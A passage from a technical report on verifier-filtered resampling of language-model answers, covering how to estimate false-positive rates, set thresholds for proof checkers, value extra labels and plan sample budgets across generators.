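| 0.154 to 0.179 | 3 | 7.2% |
| 0.179 to 0.345 | 2 | 82.3% |
| above 0.345 | 1 | 6.3% |

The probability that unlimited sampling is best is only 3.4%, because the switch point lies near the edge of the interval. The interval alone makes the decision seem more uncertain than it is.

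### Choosing n from the estimate

The loss from a wrong choice of n depends on the direction of the error. If the true FPR is 0.25 and the system samples without limit, it gets 0.432 per task instead of the 0.472 available at n = 2, a loss of 0.040. If the true FPR is 0.10 and the system stops at 2, it gets 0.587 instead of 0.646, a loss of 0.059. Stopping too early causes the larger loss but is much less likely to be the mistake, because the probability of an FPR of 0.10 or less, given the pilot, is only about 0.1%.

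Averaging the reward over the Beta distribution weighs both the size and the probability of each mistake. At a cost ratio of 1 and a TPR of 1, the first attempt is worth 0.5592 − 0.4408·FPR, which averages 0.449. The second is worth

(1 − FPR)·(0.1131 − 0.3277·FPR)

With g = 1 − FPR, this becomes 0.3277·g² − 0.2146·g. For the Beta distribution above, g averages 0.75 and g² averages (39 × 40)/(52 × 53), or 0.566. The second attempt is therefore worth 0.3277 × 0.566 − 0.2146 × 0.75, or about +0.025. The same method gives −0.010 for the third attempt, so the best n on average is 2.

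A more cautious method is to assume the worst FPR in the interval and choose the n with the highest reward at that FPR. For every n, the reward falls as the FPR rises, so the worst case is the upper end of the interval, 0.382. The second attempt lowers the reward by 0.007 there, and this method gives n = 1.

A third method is to choose the n with the smallest maximum regret over the interval. Regret is how much worse a given n performs than the best n for the true FPR.

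| n | Reward at FPR 0.131 | Reward at FPR 0.25 | Reward at FPR 0.382 | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.449 | 0.391 | 0.449 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.472 | 0.384 | 0.474 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.461 | 0.362 | 0.464 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.452 | 0.349 | 0.455 | 0.042 |
| no limit | 0.586 | 0.334 + 0.098 = 0.432 | 0.334 | 0.440 | 0.057 |

A higher n makes the reward more sensitive to an error in the estimated FPR. At n = 1, the reward is 0.058 higher with an FPR of 0.25 than with an FPR of 0.382. With no limit on n, it is 0.098 higher, which is why the table splits that entry into a sum.

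Averaging, regret and simply putting the estimate of 0.24 into the model all give n = 2. Only the worst-case rule gives n = 1. Choosing n = 1 gains 0.007 at the upper end of the interval but loses 0.023 at an FPR of 0.25. This is a poor trade at this cost ratio, since the probability of an FPR above 0.382 is only about 2%.

The methods' results differ more at a cost ratio of 4, where the choice is mainly between one attempt and none. The value of the first attempt is 0.5592 − 1.7632·FPR, which is positive when the FPR is below 0.317. Its average value is +0.118, so averaging gives n = 1. However, there is a 13% probability that the true FPR is above 0.317, in which case the system should abstain. At the upper end of the interval, the attempt's value is −0.114, so the worst-case rule gives n = 0. The largest regret is 0.114 for n = 1 and 0.329 for n = 0, so the regret rule gives n = 1, as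 averaging does.

Averaging suits a system that handles many similar tasks and can tolerate a bad month. The worst-case rule makes more sense if the losses from a mistaken estimate would be hard to reverse, as with security bugs that spread through a codebase before anyone notices. But its result depends heavily on the confidence level. A 99% interval would raise the worst-case FPR further and make the rule abstain more often. If a wrong answer is worse than the cost ratio implies, raising the ratio is more transparent than widening the interval.

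### What more labels would be worth

More labels are worth collecting only if they might change n. Their value can't exceed the gain from knowing the FPR exactly, known as the expected value of perfect information. This is the reward of the best n at each possible FPR, averaged over the Beta distribution, minus the average reward at n = 2. At a cost ratio of 1, it is about 0.0013 per task. Without a pilot, and with every FPR from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the same calculation gives 0.033. The 50 labels have therefore removed most of the loss from not knowing the FPR.

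The value of 50 more wrong answers is smaller, because they would still leave some uncertainty. For each possible number of acceptances among them, from 0 to 50, the calculation updates the Beta distribution, finds the best n, and records how much better that n is than 2. It then averages these gains, weighted by the probability of each result.

At a cost ratio of 1, the best n rises above 2 if the verifier accepts 5 or fewer of the new wrong answers, and falls to 1 if it accepts 23 or more. There is a 95% probability that n stays at 2. Even when n changes, the new n is usually only slightly better than the old one. The 50 extra labels are worth about 0.0002 per task, or fewer than 20 correct answers over 100,000 tasks.

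At a cost ratio of 4, the same labels are worth about 0.0023 per task, or roughly 230 correct answers over 100,000 tasks. If the verifier accepts 20 or more of the 50 (a 6% chance), the system should stop answering, which avoids a loss on every future task. The labels are about as likely as before to change the decision, but the change matters far more.

These values must exceed the total cost of labelling. Finding 50 more wrong answers requires labelling about 113 answers. At a cost ratio of 4 and with 100,000 future tasks, that is worthwhile if labelling one answer costs less than about twice the benefit of a correct answer. With 1,000 future tasks, labelling one answer would have to cost less than a fiftieth of that benefit. A team with few future tasks may therefore do better to act on the first pilot, while a team with many can justify several rounds of labelling.

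### Errors that the interval does not include

The interval of 0.131 to 0.382 assumes that the 50 wrong answers are independent. In a pilot with several samples per task, the verifier may accept all the wrong answers to one task because the tests never check the relevant input. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped data of this kind and found that, in small datasets, neither the normal interval nor its standard correction for grouping was reliable. They recommend Bayesian models that include the groups.

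In a standard approximation, N answers carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)·r) independent ones, where m is the number of answers per task and r is the correlation between the verdicts on one task. If the 50 wrong answers come from 10 tasks with 5 answers each, and the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 17 independent answers. For 4 acceptances out of 17, the exact interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.07 to 0.50. At a cost ratio of 1, the possible best choices still range from one attempt to no limit, but the extremes are now much more plausible.

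The other inputs to the model are estimates too. If the solve rate on hard tasks were 0.20 instead of 0.13, the switch point would rise from 0.149 to 0.25, the mean of the Beta distribution. Given the pilot data, the choice between a finite and an unlimited n would then be almost evenly balanced. A lower TPR reduces the switch point, from 0.149 to 0.120 at a TPR of 0.8. A full calculation would average over all these quantities jointly and would need enough samples from hard tasks to estimate their solve rates.

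The choice of n depends most on the assumption that the FPR is the same on every task. Suppose half the hard tasks have tests that catch every wrong program and the other half have tests that accept 50% of them, while easy tasks keep an FPR of 0.25. The FPR over all wrong answers is still 0.25, so a pilot could easily find 12 acceptances out of 50 again. On the hard tasks with weak tests, the system soon submits a program, right or wrong. The tasks still without a submission are mostly those with perfect tests, where another attempt can only help. At a cost ratio of 1, the best n is now unlimited and gives a reward of 0.635, compared with 0.492 at n = 2.

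That difference of 0.143 is about a hundred times what knowing the average FPR exactly would add. The invented split is extreme, since real test suites are rarely perfect, and at a cost ratio of 4 the measured curves for the Llama 3.1 models peaked within five attempts. But Stroebl and colleagues found false positives concentrated in tasks with poor tests, so some variation of this kind is likely. Iyengar allows for it by fitting a distribution of FPRs across tasks instead of a single value.

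A team can check its pilot for this problem by counting how many tasks the 12 accepted wrong answers come from. If they come from 12 different tasks, a single FPR may be a reasonable approximation. If they come from three, it is probably better to label wrong answers from more tasks, particularly hard ones, and fewer from each.

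## Measuring a verifier on labelled answers: proofs and mathematics

The pilot in the last section used invented counts of 12 acceptances among 50 wrong answers. Anyone with a real verifier has to measure these counts, and how they do so determines whether the resulting interval is meaningful. Written mathematical proofs are a hard case because no simple test can check them and an expert has to spend time labelling each one.

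### From tasks to counts

1. Decide what counts as correct. A solution with the right final answer and a broken argument may satisfy one user and be useless to another.
2. Draw tasks at random from the expected workload and split them into two groups. Use one group to adjust the verifier's prompt or threshold, and keep the other for measurement only.
3. Draw several answers to each task from the generator that the system will use, with the same prompt and settings.
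4. Have people label the answers without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
5. Run the verifier on the answers and count its acceptances separately among the correct and the wrong ones. The two shares estimate the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR).

All the answers to one task must go into the same group. A generator often repeats a mistake across its answers to a task. If those answers are split between the groups, someone may adjust the prompt to catch a mistake and then measure the verifier on that same mistake. The measured FPR would then be lower than the FPR on new tasks.

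Answers without labels also help, because running the verifier on them costs little. The share it accepts is s = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. Rearranging gives

FPR = (s − TPR·p)/(1 − p)

Suppose the verifier accepts 34% of 10,000 unlabelled answers, each to a different task. This gives the acceptance rate s to within about one percentage point. If 30 of 100 labelled answers are correct, the 95% interval for the solve rate runs from 21% to 40%. With a TPR of 0.9, a solve rate of 21% would mean an FPR of 19%, and a solve rate of 30% would mean an FPR of 10%. A solve rate of 40% is impossible at that TPR, because correct answers alone would produce an acceptance rate of 36%. The acceptance rate therefore rules out some combinations of solve rate, TPR and FPR, but labels are still needed to estimate them.

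It also allows a better choice of which answers to label. With a strict verifier, a random sample contains few accepted wrong answers, and the FPR estimate rests on those few. A team can instead label 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers and use s to restore the proportions. If 40 of the accepted answers and 2 of the rejected ones are correct, then

- correct and accepted: 0.34 × 0.80 = 0.272 of all answers
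- wrong and accepted: 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.068
- correct and rejected: 0.66 × 0.04 = 0.026
- wrong and rejected: 0.66 × 0.96 = 0.634

The FPR is 0.068/(0.068 + 0.634), or 9.7%, and the TPR is 0.272/(0.272 + 0.026), or 91%. The TPR is less certain than the FPR. If 4 of the 50 rejected answers were correct instead of 2, the TPR would fall to 84%.

### A threshold from 100 valid Putnam proofs

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested a proof checker called OSVerify on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. OSVerify first prompts a language model to look for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller pieces of it. It then prompts a model 16 times per proposed error to judge whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score, from 0 to 16, is the largest number of "yes"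 votes that any one error receives, so a high score counts against the proof. The comparison method, plain voting, prompts the model to judge the whole proof 16 times and counts the votes for rejection. Nie and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b for both methods because it was relatively weak.

Their aim was to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, with 90% confidence. They scored 100 valid solutions to problems that did not appear in the test set, sorted the scores from low to high, and set the threshold at the k-th score. The system then rejects only proofs that score above the threshold. For k they took the smallest number for which

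P(at least k successes in 100 trials, each with probability 0.95) ≤ 0.10

This gives k = 99, so the threshold may reject at most one of the 100 valid solutions. Allowing five rejections, the naive choice for a 5% limit, would give little assurance. A threshold that rejected 5% of valid proofs would reject two or fewer in a sample of 100 11.8% of the time, and one or none 3.7% of the time, so one is the most we can allow while keeping the risk of being misled below 10%. For a limit of 10%, k is 95, which allows up to five rejections.

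Nie and colleagues then applied the thresholds to 50 valid and 58 wrong solutions.

| Limit on valid proofs rejected | Method | Votes needed to reject | Valid proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Plain voting | more than 16 | 0 of 50 | 58 of 58 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 16 | 2 of 50 | 13 of 58 |
| 10% | Plain voting | 15 or more | 1 of 50 | 41 of 58 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 15 or more | 3 of 50 | 11 of 58 |

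At the 5% limit, plain voting rejects nothing. At least two of the 100 valid solutions received all 16 votes for rejection, so no usable threshold could meet the limit. But when Nie and colleagues chose the threshold using the test solutions themselves, plain voting met the same limit and rejected 38% of the wrong proofs on average. Anyone who has to fix the threshold in advance may be unable to match a published figure obtained this way.

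The test alone could not have established the 5% limit, because two rejections out of 50 are compatible with true rates from 0.5% to 13.7%. The assurance comes from the 100 held-out solutions, and it depends on future valid proofs resembling them. The 90% means that up to one in ten such samples would produce a threshold that breaks the limit.

There is some reason to doubt the resemblance. The 50 valid test solutions are official ones written by people, while the wrong ones came from three language models. A generator's correct proofs may be less tidy, and the verifier may reject more of them. Nie and colleagues also kept only the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 had marked invalid when comparing them with the official solutions, and experts then confirmed that they were wrong. The test therefore leaves out any wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 marked valid. Those are probably the hardest to catch, so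 13 out of 58 may underestimate the FPR.

### Bounding the FPR instead

The Putnam procedure limits false rejections but does not control the FPR. This suits the use Nie and colleagues intend, in which an expert reads every accepted proof. Rejecting a rare valid proof is then the serious mistake, while accepting an invalid one only adds to the expert's reading. On average, the expert reads 1/precision proofs for each valid one found. At a solve rate of 10%, with the rates measured for OSVerify at the 5% limit (a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 22%), the expert reads 3.1 proofs per valid one, compared with 10 without a verifier.

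At a cost ratio of 4, a system that submits accepted proofs without review needs a precision of 80%. With these rates, the generator would have to solve at least 48% of the tasks on a single attempt to reach that precision. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from 12% to 35%, which means the required solve rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 59%, so such a system needs a limit on the FPR.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold to stop failing AI agents early, and notes that swapping the roles of success and failure bounds the other error. For proofs, the swap means scoring 100 wrong solutions instead of 100 valid ones. The system accepts a proof only if it scores lower than the second-lowest of the 100. At most one of the wrong solutions would pass, so with 90% confidence the FPR is at most 5%.

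The number of wrong answers tested determines the lowest FPR limit that anyone can certify. Even if the verifier accepts none of them, 90% confidence that the FPR is below f requires at least ln(0.10)/ln(1 − f) wrong answers. That is 45 for a limit of 5%, 230 for 1%, and 62 for the 3.7% switch point in the last section, above which unlimited sampling is no longer worthwhile at a cost ratio of 4.

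Some verifiers can't meet a strict FPR limit without rejecting every answer. OSVerify, for example, gives a score of zero to every proof in which it proposes no error. If more than 5% of wrong proofs score zero, it can keep the FPR below 5% only by accepting nothing. Even a threshold that meets the limit may reject most correct answers, so the pilot still needs correct answers to measure the TPR at that threshold.

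When a verifier scores an agent's run after each step, a threshold that is safe for one score may fail when the system applies it to twenty. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record only the most suspicious score in each successful run and set the threshold from those extremes. They leave resampling to future work, but the same idea applies. An evaluator can collect n wrong answers for each pilot task and record only the best score among them, meaning the one closest to acceptance. A threshold set from these scores limits the share of tasks on which the system submits a wrong answer, because n attempts can produce at most n wrong answers.

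This version has one number per task, so repeated mistakes within a task don't invalidate the statistics. However, a 5% limit with n = 5 requires at least 45 tasks with five wrong answers each, and on easy tasks the generator may need many attempts to produce that many. A larger n also requires a stricter threshold, so changing n means setting the threshold again.

### Labels from first attempts are too optimistic

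In the last section's model, hard tasks make up a larger share of those still without an accepted answer after each rejection. *Mining or Synthesis?* reports human-checked figures on how this affects accepted answers in mathematics. The paper studies how to choose solutions for training a model, but the acceptance step is the same as in resampling.

For a verifier that accepts every correct answer, the paper gives one minus the precision as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the solve rate, ε is the false-positive rate and ρ is the acceptance rate. If ε is known, the solve rate can be estimated from the observed acceptance rate as (ρ − ε)/(1 − ε), or zero if that is negative.

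Suppose a verifier accepts one of N answers, an acceptance rate of 1/N. If its FPR is 5%, the estimated chance that the accepted answer is wrong is 5% for N = 2, 16% for N = 4 and 37% for N = 8. At N = 20, the estimate reaches 100% because the acceptance rate equals the FPR, so wrong answers alone would explain the acceptance. These estimates are rough because a single acceptance is weak evidence about the solve rate. The paper also proves that the expected chance of the accepted answer being wrong rises with N under a uniform prior over solve rates.

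To test the prediction, the researchers drew up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates then checked 100 accepted answers from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted answers from each group.

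| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% wrong | 35% wrong | 49% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 49% has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 34 percentage points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 28% and 35% could easily be noise.

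These percentages are high partly because the two language models had instructions to fail lucky guesses. Many of the accepted answers that failed the check presumably had the right final answer but unsound reasoning, which matters when the solutions serve as training data. A user who needs only the final number would count fewer errors, and might find a larger or smaller rise with the number of attempts.

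A pilot that labels one answer per task would miss most of the rise. Even the two-attempt group is harder than the average first attempt, because it leaves out the problems on which the verifier accepted both answers. Suppose that 70% of a system's accepted answers come from the first group in the table, 20% from the second and 10% from the third. The overall share of wrong answers is then 31.5%, but it is 49% for the fifth to eighth attempts. Anyone deciding whether to raise n from 4 to 8 needs labels on answers that the verifier accepted after at least four rejections.

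Using a language model to produce those labels would be risky. Both models in the table reproduced the rise, but they found only a quarter to a half as many errors as the mathematicians did. Ten times as many labels made the estimate more precise but did not correct this undercount.

### A calibrated score does not fix the error rates

Some verifiers give a probability instead of a verdict. A score is calibrated if, among answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other score. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example showing that a calibrated score does not always remove the need to measure anything else.

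In their example, a calibrated verifier gives 99% of answers a score of 0.005 and the other 1% a score of 0.5. Someone who wants to reject no more than 1% of correct answers rejects every answer that scores 0.01 or less. Out of 100,000 answers, 99,000 have the low score, and 495 of those are correct. Of the 1,000 with the high score, 500 are correct. The rule therefore rejects 495 of the 995 correct answers, or almost 50%.

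The same thing can happen to the FPR. Suppose the scores are calibrated, 99% of answers score 0.995 and 1% score 0.5, and we accept only scores of at least 0.99. Out of 100,000 answers, 995 are wrong, and the rule accepts 495 of them. The FPR is again about 50%, although 99.5% of the accepted answers are correct. Calibration describes how often answers with a given score are correct, while the FPR is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, which also depends on how common each score is.

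For the decision to submit, precision matters more than the FPR. Calibration is sufficient for that decision on a single attempt at the kind of tasks used for calibration, but not for resampling. In the earlier invented example with 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, 88% of the answers accepted on the first attempt were correct, so a calibrated verifier would give them a score of 0.88. On the fourth attempt only 38% of accepted answers were correct, but the verifier would still give them 0.88 because it scores each answer on its own.

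Sadhuka and colleagues also tested calibrated scores on six datasets of mathematics and question answering, where the system checked each agent run after every step. Calibrated scores did not reliably keep the share of successful runs stopped by mistake below the chosen limit, but thresholds set on held-out runs did, using a few hundred labelled runs.

### Few labels, or none

When labels are scarce, agreement between several verifiers can help estimate their error rates. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which combines reward models and LLM judges into one score. Weaver infers each verifier's error rates from how often pairs of verifiers agree. It uses labels only to estimate overall quantities such as the share of correct answers, and needs them for about 1% of the test set, or some 5 to 10 answers.

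The inference assumes that verifiers err independently once one knows whether the answer is correct. Two verifiers then both accept an answer with probability

TPR₁·TPR₂·p + FPR₁·FPR₂·(1 − p)

Weaver searches for the rates that best fit both the observed agreements and each verifier's acceptance-rate equation. For example, if two verifiers each have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the solve rate is 0.3, each accepts 34% of answers and both accept the same 25%. Given those percentages and the solve rate, the true rates are the only pair with the TPR above the FPR that fits.

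This calculation makes each verifier look more reliable than it is if the two share mistakes, as language models trained on similar data may well do. Suppose that both verifiers accept the same wrong answer 5% of the time instead of the 1% that independence implies. The share of answers that both accept rises to 27.8%, and the calculation now gives a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.076. The precision ceiling seems to be 84% when it is 79%. At a cost ratio of 4, the break-even precision is 80%, so this error reverses the decision.

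The small labelled set adds uncertainty. If 5 of 10 labelled answers are correct, the 95% interval for the share of correct answers runs from 19% to 81%. Weaver uses its estimates to pick the best of several candidates. With the verifiers' error rates held fixed, a wrong estimate of the share doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor. But it can change the choice of n or the decision to abstain, since both depend on the odds themselves.

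Weaver's accuracy at picking answers was 13.5% higher than majority voting's on average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also fitted the ensemble's weights directly to 1% of the labels, and accuracy was 20.1% lower on average than with weights fitted to all of them. A small number of labels was therefore more useful for estimating one overall quantity than for fitting every verifier's weight.

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. Agreement between pairs of verifiers isn't enough to determine the solve rate, but agreement among groups of three is, if the three err independently given whether the answer is correct. FUSE also requires that more than half of the verifiers do better than chance. Without that assumption, the data would fit equally well with the correct and wrong answers swapped and the good verifiers treated as the bad ones.

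Lee and colleagues don't expect independence to hold for language models. In 7 of 10 settings, an older method that assumes it picked answers less accurately than a simple average of the verifiers' scores. FUSE therefore computes a statistic from the scores alone that would be zero if the verifiers were independent in groups of three, and sets each verifier's cut-off to minimise this statistic. With this adjustment, FUSE typically matched or beat methods that use some labels.

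A high value of the statistic proves that the assumption fails, but a low value doesn't prove that it holds, because verifiers that all accept the same persuasive wrong answer agree just as they would on a correct one. Both papers evaluate their methods mainly by how often the methods pick a correct answer, which is weak evidence that the estimated FPRs are good enough for choosing n. A team could use either method to rank answers or decide which ones to label, and still measure the combined verifier's FPR on labelled wrong answers.

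### Errors in the labels

The labels may be wrong even when experts supply them. The Hard2Verify benchmark of model-written proofs contains 200 solutions with 1,860 step-by-step labels from mathematicians. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 solutions and changed five of the 42 labelled valid to invalid, and an expert independently confirmed the changes. One of the five cited a theorem that does not exist, and another proved only half of what the problem required.

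A third was about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The rest of the proof depended on the claim that the pieces must then be parallel strips. Three pieces are enough for a counterexample, with one rectangle across the top half and two side by side below it. The lower two meet in the middle of the upper one's bottom edge, so no three rectangles share a corner, yet the pieces are not parallel strips. The claim had originally been labelled correct.

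With the original labels, a perfect verifier would have seemed to reject 5 of 42 valid solutions, a TPR of 88%. The opposite mistake, labelling a correct answer as wrong, inflates the FPR, as with the ambiguous HumanEval tasks. If a share e of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, the measured FPR is

(1 − e)·FPR + e·TPR

With a true FPR of 5%, a TPR of 95% and e = 5%, the measured FPR is 9.5%, almost twice the true value. Labelling errors inflate the measured FPR more for a better verifier, because it accepts more of the correct answers that were mislabelled as wrong.

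Reference answers cause similar trouble when a program does the labelling. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes a problem that asks for two values, the integer part of √2 and the reciprocal of its decimal part, but the reference gives only the second. A program that compares final answers may accept a response that omits the first value, or mark a complete response wrong.

Correcting label errors only where the label and the verifier disagree overstates the verifier's accuracy, because each correction turns an apparent verifier mistake into a success, while cases where both are wrong stay hidden. A fairer check also relabels a random sample of the cases where they agree.

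### When to measure again

The FPR needs to be measured again when the generator changes, as the HumanEval results showed, or when the verifier's prompt, model or threshold changes. Measuring it again for new tasks is just as important. Nie and colleagues report OSVerify's results on three sets of problems, with the threshold chosen for each set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. With the same underlying model, the FPR was about 15% on Hard2Verify, 30% on the Putnam problems and 42% on a set of research problems.

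Between measurements, the acceptance rate can reveal a change without any new labels. If a verifier has been accepting 34% of answers and suddenly accepts 40% of the next 1,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation, provided that the answers are to different tasks. But the acceptance rate can also stay steady when the solve rate and FPR both change. In the running example, if the solve rate falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while the FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the verifier still accepts 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 34% of answers, but precision drops from 79% to 53%. Labelling 50 accepted answers would expose the change, since only about 26 of them would be correct instead of 40.

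## Planning from a labelled pilot: programming contests and MATH

The earlier worked example had a single generator, so the only choice was how many samples to draw. Many teams can also choose between models at different prices, where one sample from a large model costs as much as several from a small one. SPLIT, a planning method that Iyengar released as a preprint in October 2026, uses a labelled pilot to make these choices together. It estimates how solve rates and verifier errors vary across tasks, then searches for the generators, sample counts and number of verifier calls that should solve the most new tasks within a budget.

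### Solve rates

The pilot has the same number of samples for every task, typically 8 to 64. SPLIT assumes that a generator's solve rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, set its average and spread. It picks the α and β that make the pilot's counts of correct answers most probable. The average coverage at n samples is then

1 − β/(α+β) · (β+1)/(α+β+1) · … · (β+n−1)/(α+β+n−1)

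For example, α = 0.33 and β = 0.90 give an average solve rate of 27% and a coverage of 61% at ten samples, matching the earlier figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the same fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. An earlier method sorted each task's observed share of correct answers into bins and fitted a beta distribution to the bins. They found that this method put too much weight on low solve rates and underestimated coverage at large n. Fitting the counts directly avoids this problem.

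The fitted distribution also corrects the estimates for individual tasks. With the parameters above, a task with no correct answers in 32 samples has an estimated solve rate of 1.0% instead of zero, and a 51% chance of at least one correct answer in the next 256 samples. For a task with 8 correct answers in 32, the estimate stays close to 25%.

The 51% may be far too high, because a beta distribution gives no weight to a solve rate of exactly zero. SPLIT can add a separate share of unsolvable tasks, or replace the beta distribution with weights on 200 possible solve rates, including zero. Iyengar compared the beta distribution with the 200 weights by treating 175 software agents as repeated attempts at the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Twenty-six of the issues were not resolved by any agent. Coverage forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points with the beta distribution and 2.2 points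 with the 200 weights.

Kazdan and colleagues suggest spending more of the pilot on hard tasks. They give the next sample to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. In simulations with a few very hard tasks, this predicted coverage much better than equal sampling, but they could not isolate its benefit on real data. It might also help in choosing n, because it collects wrong answers on hard tasks, where the decision to keep sampling depends on the false-positive rate (FPR).

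### Error rates that differ between tasks

The most damaging assumption in the worked example was that every task has the same FPR. SPLIT drops this assumption by fitting a second beta distribution to the per-task counts of accepted wrong answers. Its simpler verifier model still uses one true-positive rate (TPR) for all tasks.

Iyengar's simulated verifier for MATH has a TPR of 0.9 and per-task FPRs that follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8. The FPRs average 0.1 but vary widely, with about 46% of tasks below 1% and 5% above 50%. On tasks with a solve rate of 0.3, the precision ceiling averages 85.9%, compared with 79.4% if every task had an FPR of 0.1.

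The simpler model treats a task's FPR as unrelated to its difficulty. A second version lets the solve rate, TPR and FPR vary together, which matters if tests are weaker on hard tasks. The simpler model had a smaller forecasting error on CodeContests (2.1 points against 2.6), while the second had a slightly smaller error on HumanEval (1.7 against 1.9). To choose between them, SPLIT can fit both to half of each task's pilot samples and keep the one that better predicts the success rate at the full pilot size.

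### Generators that fail on the same tasks

Adding a second generator helps most if it can solve tasks the first one can't. Suppose model A succeeds on 60% of attempts at easy tasks and 2% at hard ones, while model B succeeds on 10% and 5%. Half the tasks are easy, half are hard, and the verifier is perfect. Ten samples from A cover 59% of tasks and ten from B cover 53%, but five from each cover 65%. B is much weaker on average, but the tasks left after A has failed several times are mostly hard ones, on which B is better.

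Tasks that are hard for one real model are usually hard for others. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and 38 of the 128 problems have a solve rate below 5% for both models.

SPLIT represents this with a Gaussian copula, a standard way of linking two distributions without changing either one. For each simulated task, it draws two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ and converts each to a percentile. It uses one percentile to look up a solve rate in A's distribution and the other to look one up in B's. If ρ is 1, the tasks have the same order of difficulty for both models, and if ρ is 0, the two orders are unrelated. SPLIT picks the ρ that best fits the pair's pilot counts, then simulates several thousand tasks.

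The estimated correlations on MATH and CodeContests ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. For the Llama and Gemma pair on MATH, mixing the models produced a gain of 1.6 percentage points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, while the prediction assuming independence was 5. Across pairs, SPLIT's predictions of the gain were off by 0.43 points on average, compared with 2.81 when assuming independence.

A Gaussian copula may still underestimate how often many models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, but a Gaussian copula fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. A copula that allows for more joint failures predicted only 2.6%. The likely cause is a group of problems that every model fails, which correlations between pairs can't represent. Chen found that the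 gap widens with more models, so it should matter less for SPLIT, which mixed at most two generators in its searches. Chen also modelled single right or wrong answers instead of solve rates, so the size of the error may be different for solve rates.

The correlation needs measuring again when the models change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

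### The success formula for several generators

For each simulated task, SPLIT calculates the chance of submitting a correct answer if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. As in the proof for one generator, each candidate gets a random arrival time u between 0 and 1, and the system submits the earliest accepted candidate. Generator m supplies n_m samples. Each sample is both correct and accepted with probability a_m, and is accepted, whether or not it is correct, with probability s_m.

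A correct, accepted candidate that arrives at time u wins if no other accepted candidate arrived before it. Each other candidate from generator l was accepted and arrived earlier with probability s_l·u. The success probability is therefore

∫₀¹ Σ_m n_m·a_m·(1 − s_m·u)^(n_m − 1) · Π_(l≠m) (1 − s_l·u)^(n_l) du

Take the earlier verifier, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and a task that A solves 30% of the time and B 10%. For A, a is 0.27 and s is 0.34; for B, they are 0.09 and 0.18. With one sample from each, the integral is

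0.27 × (1 − 0.18/2) + 0.09 × (1 − 0.34/2) = 0.320

Two samples from A would succeed 44.8% of the time. With unlimited samples in equal numbers, the mixture's ceiling is (0.27 + 0.09)/(0.34 + 0.18), or 69%, compared with 79% for A alone. Adding a weaker generator can therefore lower the ceiling on a task, even though it adds attempts.

With several generators, the order in which the system checks their samples also matters. If it checks A's sample first and submits it if accepted, the success rate is 32.9%. If it checks B's first, the rate is 31.1%. The formula gives the average of the two, so a system that checks the more reliable generator first can do slightly better than SPLIT predicts.

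### Choosing a configuration

A configuration specifies one generator or a mixture, the share of the budget for each, and the number of verifier calls per answer. The prices then determine the sample counts. A generator with share w of a budget B supplies

w·B/(price of a sample + price of its verifier calls)

samples, rounded down. One sample from an 8-billion-parameter model costs 1 unit, so one from Llama-3-70B costs 8.75. If tests are free, a budget of 16 buys 16 samples from the small model or one from the large one. An even split buys eight small samples and no large ones, because 8 units are not enough for a large sample. A quarter for the small model and the rest for the large one buys four and one.

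SPLIT averages the success formula over its simulated tasks for each configuration and chooses the configuration with the highest average. The same approach can set the number of LLM-judge calls or the score threshold for a software agent's patches, and an online version updates the plan as tasks resolve.

Iyengar tested the planner on 140 CodeContests tasks, using Brown and colleagues' samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. The verifier was each task's public tests, the examples that come with the problem, and the full set of tests provided the ground truth. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs against both. Since the full set includes the public tests, every program labelled correct passes the verifier, so the TPR is 1.

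In each of ten random splits, SPLIT chose a plan for each budget using 32 samples per task from half the tasks, and Iyengar scored those plans on the other half. The table gives each method's regret in percentage points, relative to the best configuration in hindsight. The MATH experiment used 128 problems, five Llama 3 and Gemma models, and the simulated verifier described above.

| Method | CodeContests, public tests | MATH, simulated verifier |
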